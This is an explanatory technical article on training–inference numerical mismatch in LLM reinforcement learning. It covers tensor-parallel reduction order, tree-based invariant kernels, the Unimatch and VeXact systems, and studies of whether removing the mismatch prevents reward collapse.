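Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions within one GPU, but most rollout engines split each weight matrix across several GPUs. This is called tensor parallelism (TP), and the number of GPUs is the TP size. Changing the TP size regroups some of the sums, which can change the model's token probabilities. Engineers can prevent this by using the same order of additions at every TP size, or by rearranging the calculation so that the order doesn't matter.

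### How tensor parallelism splits a sum

Consider two small layers, one after the other, on GPUs A and B. The first layer multiplies its input by a matrix with four columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2&1\\0&1&1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&4&7\end{pmatrix}$$

GPU A stores the first two columns and computes 1 and 2. GPU B stores the last two and computes 4 and 7. Engineers call such a layer column-parallel. Each GPU computes the entire sum for each of its outputs, so dividing the columns among more GPUs doesn't change any of the additions.

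The second layer multiplies those four numbers by a matrix with four rows. GPU A already has the 1 and the 2, so it stores the two rows that go with them, and GPU B stores the other two. This layer is row-parallel:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&4&7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}7&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{GPU A}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}14&11\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{GPU B}}=\begin{pmatrix}21&13\end{pmatrix}$$

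Neither GPU has a finished output, so they exchange their partial results and add them, which is called an all-reduce. The first output is 1 + 6 + 0 + 14. A single GPU would compute ((1 + 6) + 0) + 14, while two GPUs compute (1 + 6) + (0 + 14). The totals agree here because adding small whole numbers requires no rounding, but they may differ when the sums are rounded.

Pairing the layers this way saves communication, because the first layer leaves each part of its output on the GPU that uses it in the second. According to Zhang and colleagues, vLLM's version of a dense Qwen3 model makes the last matrix of each attention block and each feed-forward block row-parallel, and the other large matrices column-parallel. Every layer of the model therefore contains two multiplications whose results depend on the TP size.

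Rounding adds to the effect of the grouping. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary engines round each GPU's partial sum to BF16 before the all-reduce, even if the GPU used a more precise format internally. The TP size therefore also determines which intermediate totals lose precision.

### Why the two programs use different TP sizes

Rollout engines often run at TP 4 or 8 to generate text faster. An FSDP trainer also splits its weights across GPUs, but it gathers each layer's full weights before using them, so it computes as if on one GPU. A Megatron trainer can also use tensor parallelism, usually at whatever size best fits its memory. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a run on GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, in which the engine used TP 8 and the trainer used TP 2.

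An engine can also use less tensor parallelism (TP) than the trainer. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an engine that replaced the trainer's TP 8 layout for attention with a full copy of the attention weights on each of eight GPUs. This removed an all-reduce from every layer and increased throughput, but it meant that attention ran at TP 1 in the engine and TP 8 in the trainer.

Batch-invariant kernels barely reduce the mismatch between different tensor-parallel (TP) sizes. Zhu's team used these kernels to replay the same answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B at TP 4 and TP 2, then compared the log-probabilities. The average gap was 98.3% as large as the gap between an ordinary engine and an ordinary trainer.

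Removing most of the causes does little to shrink the gap while even one remains. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues took two runs that matched bit for bit and, in one of them, changed one number in one token's input to the first layer by the smallest possible amount. On the tokens that followed, the log-probabilities differed by 69 to 91% of the ordinary gap. Attention carries the error to every later token, and in a mixture-of-experts model the error can also change which experts are chosen.

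Using the same TP size in both programs is not enough either. When the same researchers combined this with batch-invariant kernels, router replay, a more precise output layer and several corrections to the loss, 27 to 34% of the ordinary gap remained. Most of the remaining gap came from the trainer, which didn't reproduce its own results from one run to the next.

### One tree for every sum

In November 2025, Zhang, Ding and colleagues published a remedy, Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK), which replaces the kernels for the row-parallel layers and the all-reduce that follows them. Zhang and colleagues presented the full paper at ICML in 2026.

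A matrix multiplication kernel computes each output as a sum of $K$ products, which it splits into tiles of $B$ products each. This gives $T_K = K/B$ tiles, each with its own partial sum. With 4,096 products and tiles of 256, $T_K$ is 16. An ordinary kernel adds each partial sum to a running total. TBIK adds the partial sums of neighboring tiles in pairs, then adds neighboring results in pairs until one number remains, so the additions form a binary tree with the tiles at the bottom.

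On $C$ GPUs, each GPU holds $T_K/C$ neighboring tiles and computes the lowest

$$L=\log_2\frac{T_K}{C}$$

levels of the tree by itself. The top $\log_2 C$ levels take place between GPUs. With 16 tiles, a single GPU computes all four levels. On four GPUs, each one computes two levels, and the all-reduce computes the other two.

To see why the TP size can't affect the result, write $T$ for the value of the whole tree and $\oplus$ for a single addition with rounding. The tree's definition is

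$$T(k_1,\dots,k_N)=T(k_1,\dots,k_{N/2})\;\oplus\;T(k_{N/2+1},\dots,k_N).$$

On two GPUs, each GPU computes one of the two terms on the right, and the all-reduce adds them. Splitting each half again by the same rule gives the four-GPU case, and splitting once more gives eight. The TP size only changes the level at which additions switch from happening inside a GPU to happening between GPUs. The same pairs of numbers are added in every case, so the totals are bitwise identical.

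The proof requires the TP size to be a power of two and each GPU to hold the same number of consecutive tiles, so it doesn't cover TP 3 or TP 6. It also assumes that each tile's partial sum is the same in every setup, which requires the same tile size and hardware instructions. Finally, $\oplus$ must be the same operation at every level. If GPUs rounded to BF16 when they exchanged totals but not when they added internally, the result would again depend on the TP size.

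The number of tiles isn't always a power of two. In Qwen3-1.7B, the last feed-forward matrix has sums of 6,144 products, or 24 tiles of 256. TBIK then adds a few tiles in sequence before the tree begins. Groups of three give eight starting points, enough for eight GPUs with one group each. The order stays fixed as long as no group straddles two GPUs. (The condition printed in the paper also divides by the number of GPUs, apparently by mistake.)

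The all-reduce also needed custom code, because tensor parallelism usually runs within one machine, where NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, passes data along a chain. NCCL can add in a tree only between machines. In TBIK's version for four GPUs, GPU 1 sends its total to GPU 0 while GPU 3 sends its total to GPU 2. GPU 2 then sends their combined total to GPU 0, which computes the final result and passes it back down the tree.

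### The same eight numbers on one, two and four GPUs

Suppose a row-parallel layer has eight tiles with partial sums 256, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the hardware rounds every total to BF16. As before, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

On a single GPU that adds in sequence, the total stays at 256. On two GPUs, the first still gets 256, but the second adds four ones and gets 4, so the all-reduce gives 260. On four GPUs, the partial totals are 256, 2, 2 and 2, which sum to 262.

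The fixed tree always computes

$$\big((256+1)+(1+1)\big)+\big((1+1)+(1+1)\big)=(256+2)+(2+2)=262.$$

| GPUs | Total on each GPU, adding in sequence | Result in sequence | Result with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 262 |
| 2 | 256, 4 | 260 | 262 |
| 4 | 256, 2, 2, 2 | 262 | 262 |

The exact sum is 263, so the tree's answer is consistent but not exact. It happens to be close here because the tree adds the small numbers together before adding the large one. Real kernels keep running totals in FP32, which makes such differences much smaller.

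### Do the outputs really match?

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They ran each problem at four TP sizes (1, 2, 4 and 8) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), which makes 12 configurations. Qwen3-32B did not fit on one GPU, so it had nine. The engine sampled at random but with a fixed seed, so a fully deterministic engine would always write the same answer. On L40S GPUs, the average number of different answers to each AIME problem was:

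| Model | Configurations | Ordinary BF16 | Batch-invariant kernels | With the tree as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B wrote a different answer in every configuration. The batch-invariant figures are close to 8 because that is the most answers those kernels could produce. TP 1 and TP 2 each gave one answer for all three batch sizes. At TP 4 and TP 8, the all-reduce still depended on the batch, so each TP size could give up to three answers. vLLM's later fix to the order of its all-reduce should lower the maximum to four, one for each TP size.

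The probabilities show the same pattern as the replays by Zhu's team. At each position, the researchers compared the probabilities of the five most likely tokens across configurations and recorded the largest difference. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, that difference averaged 0.0100 with ordinary kernels, 0.0091 with batch-invariant ones and exactly zero with the tree. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, batch invariance alone slightly increased the average difference.

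These tests required an engine without CUDA graphs or prefix caching. vLLM also didn't let users turn off chunked prefill, which sometimes changed the results when memory was short. For Qwen3-32B at TP 2 on the L40S, the researchers avoided this problem by processing one request at a time, so the test of that configuration provides little evidence about different batch sizes.

The team compared the engine with a trainer by running Qwen3-8B in vLLM at TP 4 and in FSDP at TP 1. Batch-invariant kernels narrowed the gap in token probabilities only slightly, and adding the tree eliminated it. This worked only because the two programs already matched in every other respect. The team had given FSDP vLLM's kernels for attention, normalization and the other operations, and had made vLLM use the same attention kernel for processing prompts as for generating answers.

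### What the tree costs

A normal kernel needs one running total for each output. A tree kernel has to store partial sums until it can pair them. It holds the first tile's sum until it has the second's, then holds their total until it has the total of the third and fourth, and so on, much like carrying digits in binary addition. It therefore needs at least $L$ stored totals for each output, and it spends extra time moving and adding them.

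For one large matrix multiplication in BF16, the tree kernel reached about 120 trillion operations per second, 63% of the 190 trillion that cuBLAS achieved. It did worse when the batch had few tokens, because its tile size is fixed. In FP32 the two were about equally fast.

The slowdown for a complete engine depends on the lengths of the prompts and answers. With Qwen3-8B on four H20 GPUs and 64 requests at a time, the deterministic version took 22 to 63% longer than the ordinary one. Batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this and the tree for another 5 to 30. Most of the tree's share came from matrix multiplication, while the custom all-reduce added at most 10%. The GPUs had fast NVLink connections, so the all-reduce could add more time on machines without them.

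Zhu's team measured a much larger loss. On a mixture-of-experts model, their adaptation of TBIK ran the forward operations at no more than 36% of the ordinary speed. This figure may be somewhat pessimistic, because they compared whole groups of operations with the fastest standard versions and were testing a rival to their own system. Their paper also reports that systems that impose a common order lose up to 91% of training throughput, but that figure comes from a system whose rollout engine uses no tensor parallelism, so it doesn't measure the slowdown caused by the tree.

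### A first training run

Zhang's team also used the kernels in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using four L40S GPUs with the engine at TP 4 and FSDP at TP 1. Pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, reached 0.73 with the tree, 0.68 with batch-invariant kernels alone and 0.60 with ordinary BF16. The run with the tree passed 0.60 within 20 steps, and the KL divergence between the engine and FSDP was zero throughout.

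The paper describes this as evidence that closing the numerical gap is critical, but the run is too limited to show that. The model is small, the problems are easy and answers were at most 512 tokens long, so there was little room for errors to accumulate. The team trained on 256 questions and evaluated on 64, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.68 amounts to about three evaluation questions. The paper mentions no repeated runs with other seeds, so chance could explain much of the ranking.

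The intermediate result is also odd because batch-invariant kernels produced eight of the 13 points of improvement while leaving a clear gap in probabilities. If that gap caused the poor performance, eliminating it should help far more than narrowing it. The batch sizes (64 for rollouts and 32 for training) also suggest two updates per rollout batch, in which case the second update would have been slightly off-policy even with identical arithmetic.

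The run shows that a complete training loop can work with zero mismatch while the engine uses four GPUs for each matrix. Larger and longer runs provide better evidence about rewards.

### From weight matrices to experts

TBIK covers only tensor parallelism in dense models. In mixture-of-experts models, engines commonly use expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. A token's output is a weighted sum of its chosen experts' outputs. Fast communication libraries add the outputs of the experts on each GPU before combining the results across GPUs, so moving an expert to another GPU changes how the sum is grouped.

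IsoExec, which Jiang and the SkyRL team released in August 2026, extends the idea to this case by adding expert outputs in the order the router chose them, regardless of which GPUs hold the experts. It also covers sequence parallelism, in which each GPU keeps only its slice of the all-reduce's result. The values in each slice are bitwise identical to those from the full all-reduce because they are summed in the same tree.

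For weight matrices, IsoExec divides each sum into a few long segments and builds the tree over those segments rather than over every tile. Within a segment, the GPU's matrix units add in a fixed sequence and keep the totals in FP32. Ordinary NCCL transfers carry the partial results between GPUs, so the method needs no custom communication kernel. Both programs load a shared list of every setting that can affect rounding, including the TP sizes for which a tree has passed its tests. IsoExec rejects any attempt to start the engine at an untested size.

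According to Zhu and colleagues, the open-source project RL-Kernel and vLLM's published training recipe for the model Kimi K3.1 also use a fixed tree. In October 2026, a developer proposed one for Megatron that would make the sum over experts independent of the number of GPUs.

Fixing the order in which expert outputs are added requires more communication. The vLLM recipe sends each expert's output separately to the GPU that needs it, because adding outputs along the way would change the grouping. Using a common format can also reduce accuracy. If the engine spreads its experts over 32 GPUs and rounds a partial sum on each, a trainer with eight GPUs must also round 32 partial sums to get the same result. Zhu's team found that rounding to BF16 on each of two to eight GPUs increased the average error of this step by 25 to 44% compared with rounding once.

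### Avoiding the sum instead of ordering it

Zhu and colleagues, mainly at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, took a different approach in a system called Unimatch. Where possible, it splits matrices so that each sum is computed on a single GPU.

In the example with GPUs A and B, the second layer would become column-parallel too. GPU A would store the whole first column (1, 3, 0 and 2) and compute 1 + 6 + 0 + 14 = 21 by itself, in the same order as a single GPU would. GPU B would compute 13. The engine would then place the two outputs side by side, which involves no rounding. The drawback is that A first needs the 4 and the 7 from B, and B needs the 1 and the 2 from A.

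This extra exchange roughly doubles the data sent between GPUs. Unimatch hides most of the delay by sending each finished tile to the other GPUs while the kernel computes the next. At TP 8, Unimatch took the same time as the ordinary engine to read prompts and was slightly faster at generating tokens.

Some sums have to combine terms from several GPUs, for example when the experts are on different GPUs. Unimatch converts these terms to integers, because integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as the numbers fit. With the eight partial sums from earlier, every grouping gives exactly 263. The engine then rounds once, to 264 in BF16 under the usual rule for ties.

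Choosing a scale is difficult because every GPU has to multiply its fractions by the same factor to turn them into integers before it has seen the terms on the other GPUs. If the factor is too large, the total overflows, and if it is too small, digits are lost. For experts, Unimatch calculates an upper limit on the size of the terms from the router's weight, the size of the token's input and a constant for each expert, then sends the scale along with the token. The limit is sometimes so loose that a term keeps fewer than eight significant bits, the precision of BF16. This happened in about one in 10,000 cases, but the average error was still lower than with ordinary BF16 sums.

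Attention needs a similar treatment when the trainer uses context parallelism, which divides a long text among GPUs. The trainer divides the text according to its final length, which isn't available to the engine during generation. Unimatch adds in floating point within fixed blocks of 128 tokens and in 64-bit integers between blocks. Softmax subtracts an offset from the attention scores to prevent overflow. Kernels normally use the largest score so far as the offset, but that depends on how the text is divided. Unimatch instead uses the largest score in the current token's block, which is the same in the engine and the trainer.

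All 180 pairs of configurations with different TP sizes gave bit-identical results, and none did after the researchers removed the mechanism that made them match. In 300 training steps on Qwen3-30B-A3B, vLLM at TP 4 and Megatron at TP 2 agreed on all 16.6 billion tokens, while ordinary versions of the programs disagreed on 88.2%. Training remained stable with the matching versions but collapsed with the ordinary ones.

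On two models with about 30 billion parameters each, a training step with Unimatch took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the ordinary programs. If others can reproduce this, exact agreement does not inherently require a large slowdown. It does take considerable engineering effort, since Unimatch has about 43,000 lines of code for one generation of NVIDIA GPUs, and any new type of layer with a sum that depends on the split needs a new kernel in both programs. The trainer's peak memory use also rose by 21 to 34%.

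### Other number formats and other GPUs

Zhang and colleagues left quantized formats to future work, and Jiang lists FP8 for mixture-of-experts models as a next step. This is a significant gap because low-precision engines have the largest mismatch. A tree can fix the order of additions, but it does not affect the rounding of weights and activations to 8 bits before those additions.

*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses one part of the problem for INT8, an 8-bit integer format. Sums of INT8 products are exact in any order, but kernels can still produce different results when they multiply the total by a scale to convert it back to floating point. The paper restricts scales to powers of two, because multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent and so causes no rounding. The method targets differences between kernels rather than between TP sizes.

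The tree also doesn't make different types of GPU give the same result. Zhang's team repeated its tests on RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and again found one answer per problem, but this shows only that results are consistent within each type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes ReproFuse, a kernel designed to give the same result on different types. It divides each sum into segments based only on the sum's length, not the GPU's number of cores, and adds the segments in ascending order. Unimatch guarantees matching results only on GPUs whose individual instructions return the same bits.

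### What users of vLLM and SGLang get

The general deterministic modes of the two main engines, vLLM and SGLang, do not yet guarantee the same result across TP sizes. vLLM's documentation includes no claim that results are equal between TP sizes. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* covers batch size and random seeds but does not mention TP size. *Miles v0.1* can align SGLang exactly with a trainer in supported configurations, but so far only for the Qwen 3 family. LMSYS plans to add more ways of splitting the model. Other research systems have the same limit. *BlockLock* (2026), for example, guarantees identical results only within one deployment, and it treats one A6000 GPU and two A6000s at TP 2 as different deployments.

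A standard engine will therefore probably give different answers when its TP size changes, even in deterministic mode. For a training run that needs exact agreement, the current options are specialized recipes such as the one for Kimi K3.1, research code such as TBIK and IsoExec, or an engine and trainer that both run at TP 1, if the model fits.

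## Does the reward stay stable when the mismatch is removed?

Several teams have tested the effect of the mismatch by training the same model twice, once with an ordinary engine and trainer and once with a pair that computes identical probabilities. In the most thorough comparisons, the reward collapsed with the ordinary pair and kept rising with the matching one. *Beyond Precision*, however, describes preventing similar collapses by lowering the learning rate without changing how either program rounds, so the cause is still in dispute.

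### How to make the two programs match

Two batch-invariant programs can still use different reduction orders, so the usual method is to run the same kernels with the same tile sizes in both.

In November 2025, the developers of vLLM and TorchTitan checked every kernel call in the forward pass and used vLLM's batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. TorchTitan also had to import vLLM's fused kernels unchanged, such as one that adds a layer's input to its output and normalizes the sum.

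Inference kernels also lack a backward pass, the code that computes gradients, because an engine never needs one. PyTorch derives gradients automatically for its own operations but not for an imported kernel, so the developers wrote them by hand. One merged kernel, for instance, contains the gate used in the feed-forward layers:

$$y = a\,\sigma(a)\,b, \qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Its backward pass needs the two derivatives

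$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial b}=a\,\sigma(a), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}=b\,\sigma(a)\big(1+a\,(1-\sigma(a))\big).$$

The engine computes no gradients, so these values have nothing to match bit for bit. They only have to be accurate derivatives of what the forward kernel computes.

vLLM and TorchTitan still had separate copies of the model's code, and a small edit to either copy could break the match. VeXact, the engine built for *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, avoids this by using the same Hugging Face model code and the same kernels as its FSDP trainer. It has batch-invariant kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and the expert layers, and it never splits a request's KV cache among cores. VeXact is mainly a diagnostic tool, because it is slow. Zhu and colleagues found that a training step took 7.3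 to 10.9 times as long with VeXact as with ordinary programs.

Some newer models are harder to match because their layers use one algorithm for training and another for generation. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has Gated DeltaNet layers, which replace the KV cache with a fixed-size running summary. The engine updates this summary after every token, while the trainer processes the text in chunks, which is much faster. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but Jiang found that the outputs of one layer differed by as much as 0.25.

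Using the token-by-token method everywhere would remove the difference but make training such a layer take 4.4 times as long. Jiang's IsoExec first computes the summary at every chunk boundary, then processes all the chunks in parallel, going token by token within each. During generation, the engine resets its summary at the same boundaries. The results match exactly, but the layer takes 43% longer in training and 38% longer in generation.

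### The first demonstrations

The vLLM and TorchTitan teams trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K for 100 steps, with the engine and trainer taking turns on one machine. When the two used matching kernels, the KL divergence was zero at every step, and the reward rose faster and ended higher than in the run with different kernels. The matching run ran 2.4 times slower. The teams' post does not describe a collapse in either run, so the comparison is about the speed of learning.

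Thinking Machines Lab had already reported a collapse in September 2025. It trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. With ordinary programs and no correction, the loss and KL divergence spiked near step 318, and the reward crashed at about the same time. With matching programs, the divergence stayed at zero and training was smooth.

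A third run kept the ordinary programs but reweighted the loss to correct for the mismatch. It also trained smoothly, and its divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. Removing the mismatch was therefore enough to prevent this collapse, but correcting for it in the loss also worked.

### Two larger comparisons with REINFORCE

The VeXact study, from May 2026, starts with REINFORCE, which makes one update from each batch and has no clipping that could hide or distort the effect of the mismatch. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics using 64 GPUs, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. The model improved for about 280 steps and then got worse with vLLM as the engine, but it kept improving with VeXact, the matching engine. VeXact also did better in the same comparison on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

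Zhu and colleagues based their comparison on this recipe but used a different trainer, Megatron, and used Unimatch, the system described in the previous section, to make the programs match. They scored each answer +1 or −1, and the table shows these scores converted to the share of correct answers.

| Measure | Ordinary programs, before the decline | Ordinary programs, after it | Matching programs, at the end |
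|---|---|---|---|
| VeXact: training reward | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| VeXact: AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |
| Unimatch: correct training answers | 70% | 11% | 74% |
| Unimatch: AIME 2024 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 36.7% |

The second comparison also shows that the damage began gradually. For the first 120 steps, the two runs' success rates on the same problems stayed within 1.1 percentage points of each other in every 20-step window. From step 121 to 220, the ordinary run trailed by 0.7 to 1.8 points in every window, and it collapsed after step 224.

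The mismatch changed during the ordinary run. Most of the gap on individual tokens has no consistent sign and partly cancels over an answer. A smaller part, which comes from the engine's sampling, always has the same sign. This one-sided part was 7 to 10% of the average gap during normal training and 51% when the collapse began. By then, the trainer was updating the model on answers that its own version would rarely have generated.

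### Recomputed or engine-reported probabilities

The trainer can recompute the old probability in GRPO's policy ratio with its own kernels, or it can use the value the engine returned when it sampled the token. Developers call the second option bypass because it skips an extra pass through the model.

The choice of denominator affects when clipping starts. The engine gave the earlier token a probability of 0.50, and the trainer gave it 0.52 at the same weights. If the token belongs to a correct answer and clipping starts at a ratio of 1.2, then with the engine's value in the denominator, the token stops contributing to the gradient when the trainer's probability reaches 0.60. With the recomputed value, it contributes until the probability reaches 0.624.

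The VeXact study tested both recomputed and engine-reported probabilities on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates from each batch. With VeXact, the two probabilities are the same, and the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the reward declined in the two stages described in the first section and ended near zero. With vLLM and engine-reported probabilities, it fell to about 0.4, with no comparable spikes in the loss. The researchers repeated the comparison with two more random seeds, with Llama-3.2-1B and with a second set of problems, and VeXact was more stable each time.

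#### Why the average divergence gave no warning

Operators often monitor training with estimates of the KL divergence based on the policy ratio $r$:

$$K_1=-\log r, \qquad K_3=(r-1)-\log r .$$

In the run with recomputed probabilities, both averages stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. In the run with engine-reported probabilities, both rose noticeably.

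Much of this difference comes from how the ratio is defined. When the trainer recomputes the old probability, both probabilities in the ratio come from the trainer, so the estimates measure only how far the weights have moved since the batch began. They cannot detect a growing gap between the trainer and the engine. $K_1$ is also weaker because positive and negative values cancel in the average.

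Comparing the engine and the trainer directly can give some warning. Zhu and colleagues applied the $K_3$ formula to the mismatch ratio between the two programs at the same weights. The resulting value rose 12 to 28 steps before the gradients and the score changed. This was later than the start of the small but steady deficit, around step 121, but it leaves time to save a checkpoint or stop the run.

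The VeXact study looked for an earlier sign of the collapse in the loss. For each unclipped token, the researchers computed $-(r-1)A$, which has the same gradient as the usual loss but is zero when $r=1$. With VeXact, the result was the same whether the denominator of $r$ was recomputed or reported by the engine. With vLLM, the engine-based values stayed near zero, but the recomputed ones split by the sign of the advantage, with the larger upward shift for tokens in wrong answers. This shift means those tokens had become more likely under the trainer's own probabilities. It is a plausible trace of a biased update, but it doesn't show that the bias caused the later collapse.

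#### Updates that go the wrong way

The run that used the probabilities reported by the engine also failed, even though they make the ratio correct. The study's explanation resembles Liang and colleagues' objection that an update can improve the trainer's version of the model without improving the engine's.

For the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the researchers recomputed the log-probabilities of past answers after the weights had changed. Tokens with a positive advantage should have become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With vLLM, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way, compared with none with VeXact.

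Measurements by Zhu and colleagues make the first figure plausible. Among tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the typical gap between the ordinary programs was 65 to 96% as large as the typical change from one update. If an update raises a token's log-probability by 0.010 nats and a difference in rounding lowers it by 0.012, the token appears to have become less likely.

VeXact's figure of zero is hard to take literally. Right and wrong answers to the same problem often begin with the same word, and because that word has the same prefix in both, one update cannot make it more likely in the right answer and less likely in the wrong one. The count must leave out such tokens or measure something narrower, such as whether the engine's and trainer's probabilities moved in the same direction. The test also covers only ten steps and does not link the misdirected tokens to a collapse.

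### A rival explanation: updates that are too large

*Beyond Precision*, from February 2026, attributes the same kind of collapse to how the weights change during training. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with vLLM and FSDP, at an initial learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The trainer made a single update from each batch, so stale data did not contribute to the collapse.

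The 4B model collapsed near step 300, and the mismatch rose sharply at about the same time. The gradient also grew during the run. The useful part of the gradient should shrink as a model gets better at its training problems, so the researchers concluded that noise made up a growing share of it. When they lowered the learning rate to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed small and the model did not collapse in the same way.

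If the mismatch were just fixed rounding noise, the learning rate should not affect it. The researchers hypothesize that large updates move the weights into regions where the same rounding errors have larger effects, but they did not test this separately.

A permanently low learning rate would slow the early, healthy part of training, so the researchers looked for a warning sign that could trigger a reduction. In both models, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, near step 110 for the 4B model and step 90 for the 8B model. The paper's upper limit on gradient error grows with the square of the answer's length, as does the classical limit in section 3, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold.

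The resulting schedule halves the learning rate at a fixed interval, about 1.8 times the step number at which this surge occurs, until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the 4B model, the rate halves at steps 204, 408 and 612 and reaches its minimum at step 816. The schedule stabilized both models, kept the mismatch low and improved their best validation scores. It also stabilized an FP16 run that had collapsed without it.

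The general approach has better support than the factor of 1.8, which is based on three intervals for each of two models. On the 4B model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps worked, while 250 only delayed the collapse. On the 8B model, 160 steps worked best, and accuracy on AIME 2024 declined with 204. The number of passes through the data was a poor predictor of when a run would collapse. A run on a quarter of the problems collapsed slightly later than one on the full set, although it had used each problem about four times as often.

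### Do the two explanations conflict?

The measurements are mostly compatible. Li and colleagues found an approximately constant numerical discrepancy, but they kept their runs short to avoid a collapse. Zhu and colleagues saw the mismatch grow shortly before their ordinary run failed, even when they compared tokens of equal uncertainty. The mismatch may therefore be fairly steady in a healthy run and grow once the run starts to go wrong, much as *Beyond Precision* describes.

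That paper measures mismatch by adding up the gaps over a whole answer, so the measure can rise simply because answers get longer. This makes its evidence of growing mismatch harder to interpret. Length alone would not explain the timing, though, since answer length surged about 200 steps before the collapse.

The disagreement is over what a collapse requires. The exact engines VeXact and Unimatch both prevented the collapse, so large updates are not sufficient on their own to cause it. *Beyond Precision* includes no run with matching programs, so it cannot show that its models would have failed without the mismatch. The FP16 run cannot show this either, because a more precise format reduces the mismatch without eliminating it.

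The success of a lower learning rate doesn't rule out the mismatch as a cause either. According to the inequality in section 3, the progress from one update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the harm from noise is proportional to its square. With a rate ten times lower, a model needs about ten times as many steps to make the same progress, and the total harm from noise is about a tenth as large. The harm per update from a constant bias, such as drift, is proportional to the learning rate, so its total over those steps would be the same.

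The run with the lower learning rate could show whether a constant bias or noise caused the collapse at step 300. With a constant bias, it should fail near step 3,000, but with noise it should get much further. The paper describes a sudden improvement in that run at around step 1,500, which is too early to distinguish the two causes.

All of these results would fit a feedback loop that needs both a rounding mismatch and a large enough learning rate. The mismatch biases the updates, and the learning rate determines how far each biased update moves the weights. If the new weights make the model more sensitive to rounding, the next update is more biased. Either exact arithmetic or a lower learning rate could then interrupt the loop. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, the mismatch rose before the size of the gradient did, which is some evidence against noisy gradients starting the process.

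### How long a mild mismatch can seem harmless

In the REINFORCE comparisons and in the runs by Thinking Machines Lab and *Beyond Precision*, ordinary programs trained successfully for 220 to 320 steps before the reward collapsed, so a shorter experiment could easily have shown no problem. Jiang's 50-step run with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is therefore consistent with these failures, even though nearly eliminating the mismatch brought no meaningful gain in reward. Zhu and colleagues would also have found almost nothing if they had stopped at step 120.

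Given this, the small demonstrations on GSM8K look less convincing. The vLLM and TorchTitan comparison lasted only 100 steps, and in the tree-kernel run by Zhang and colleagues, the matching programs did better within 20 steps. The models and settings differ, so an early benefit is possible, but chance could produce the same curves.

A larger mismatch can harm training much sooner. Jiang relays a report from Fireworks, a company that hosts and trains models, about a run on GLM-5.2 with a KL divergence of about 0.013 between the programs. That is roughly 13 times the usual level in Thinking Machines Lab's corrected run. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed near step 20. When the programs matched, clipping discarded no tokens and the run remained stable.

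### What happened at Microsoft

Marek and Ryabinin say that training diverged for Microsoft's AI team even though the team used a BF16 engine and tried to limit the mismatch. The team's own technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning over thousands of steps. The report says that small numerical discrepancies sometimes accumulated and made training diverge, but it places this early in development, before the team introduced its stability measures.

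Those measures were BF16 in both programs, router replay, and a similar replay for top-p sampling. This last replay sends the trainer a record of which tokens the engine excluded, so that the trainer can exclude them too before computing probabilities. Without it, some runs diverged within a few steps.

The report says that collapses became less frequent as the team improved both its infrastructure and its algorithms, but not that the measures ended all collapses. Many things changed at once, so this history is weak evidence for any single measure. Still, it gives little support to the claim that training diverged despite the measures, and it removes much of the conflict that Marek and Ryabinin set out to explain.

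Restarting from a checkpoint saved before a collapse often failed, because the weights had already become unstable many steps earlier. The team instead went back to a model from before reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate about a million reasoning traces that had led to correct answers in the earlier run. The failed restarts fit the slow deterioration in the VeXact and Unimatch comparisons.

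The team also lowered its learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $9\times10^{-7}$ when it allowed longer answers, because these took longer to generate and the weights had changed more by the time the trainer used the answers. The schedule in *Beyond Precision* is similar, but it lowers the rate much more and for a different reason.

### What the comparisons establish about cause

The matching and ordinary runs started from the same model and used the same data and algorithm, so the way the programs compute probabilities affected the outcome. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, and a single collapse could be chance. But several teams have seen the same pattern with different trainers and models, and the VeXact study repeated its GRPO comparison with three seeds, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

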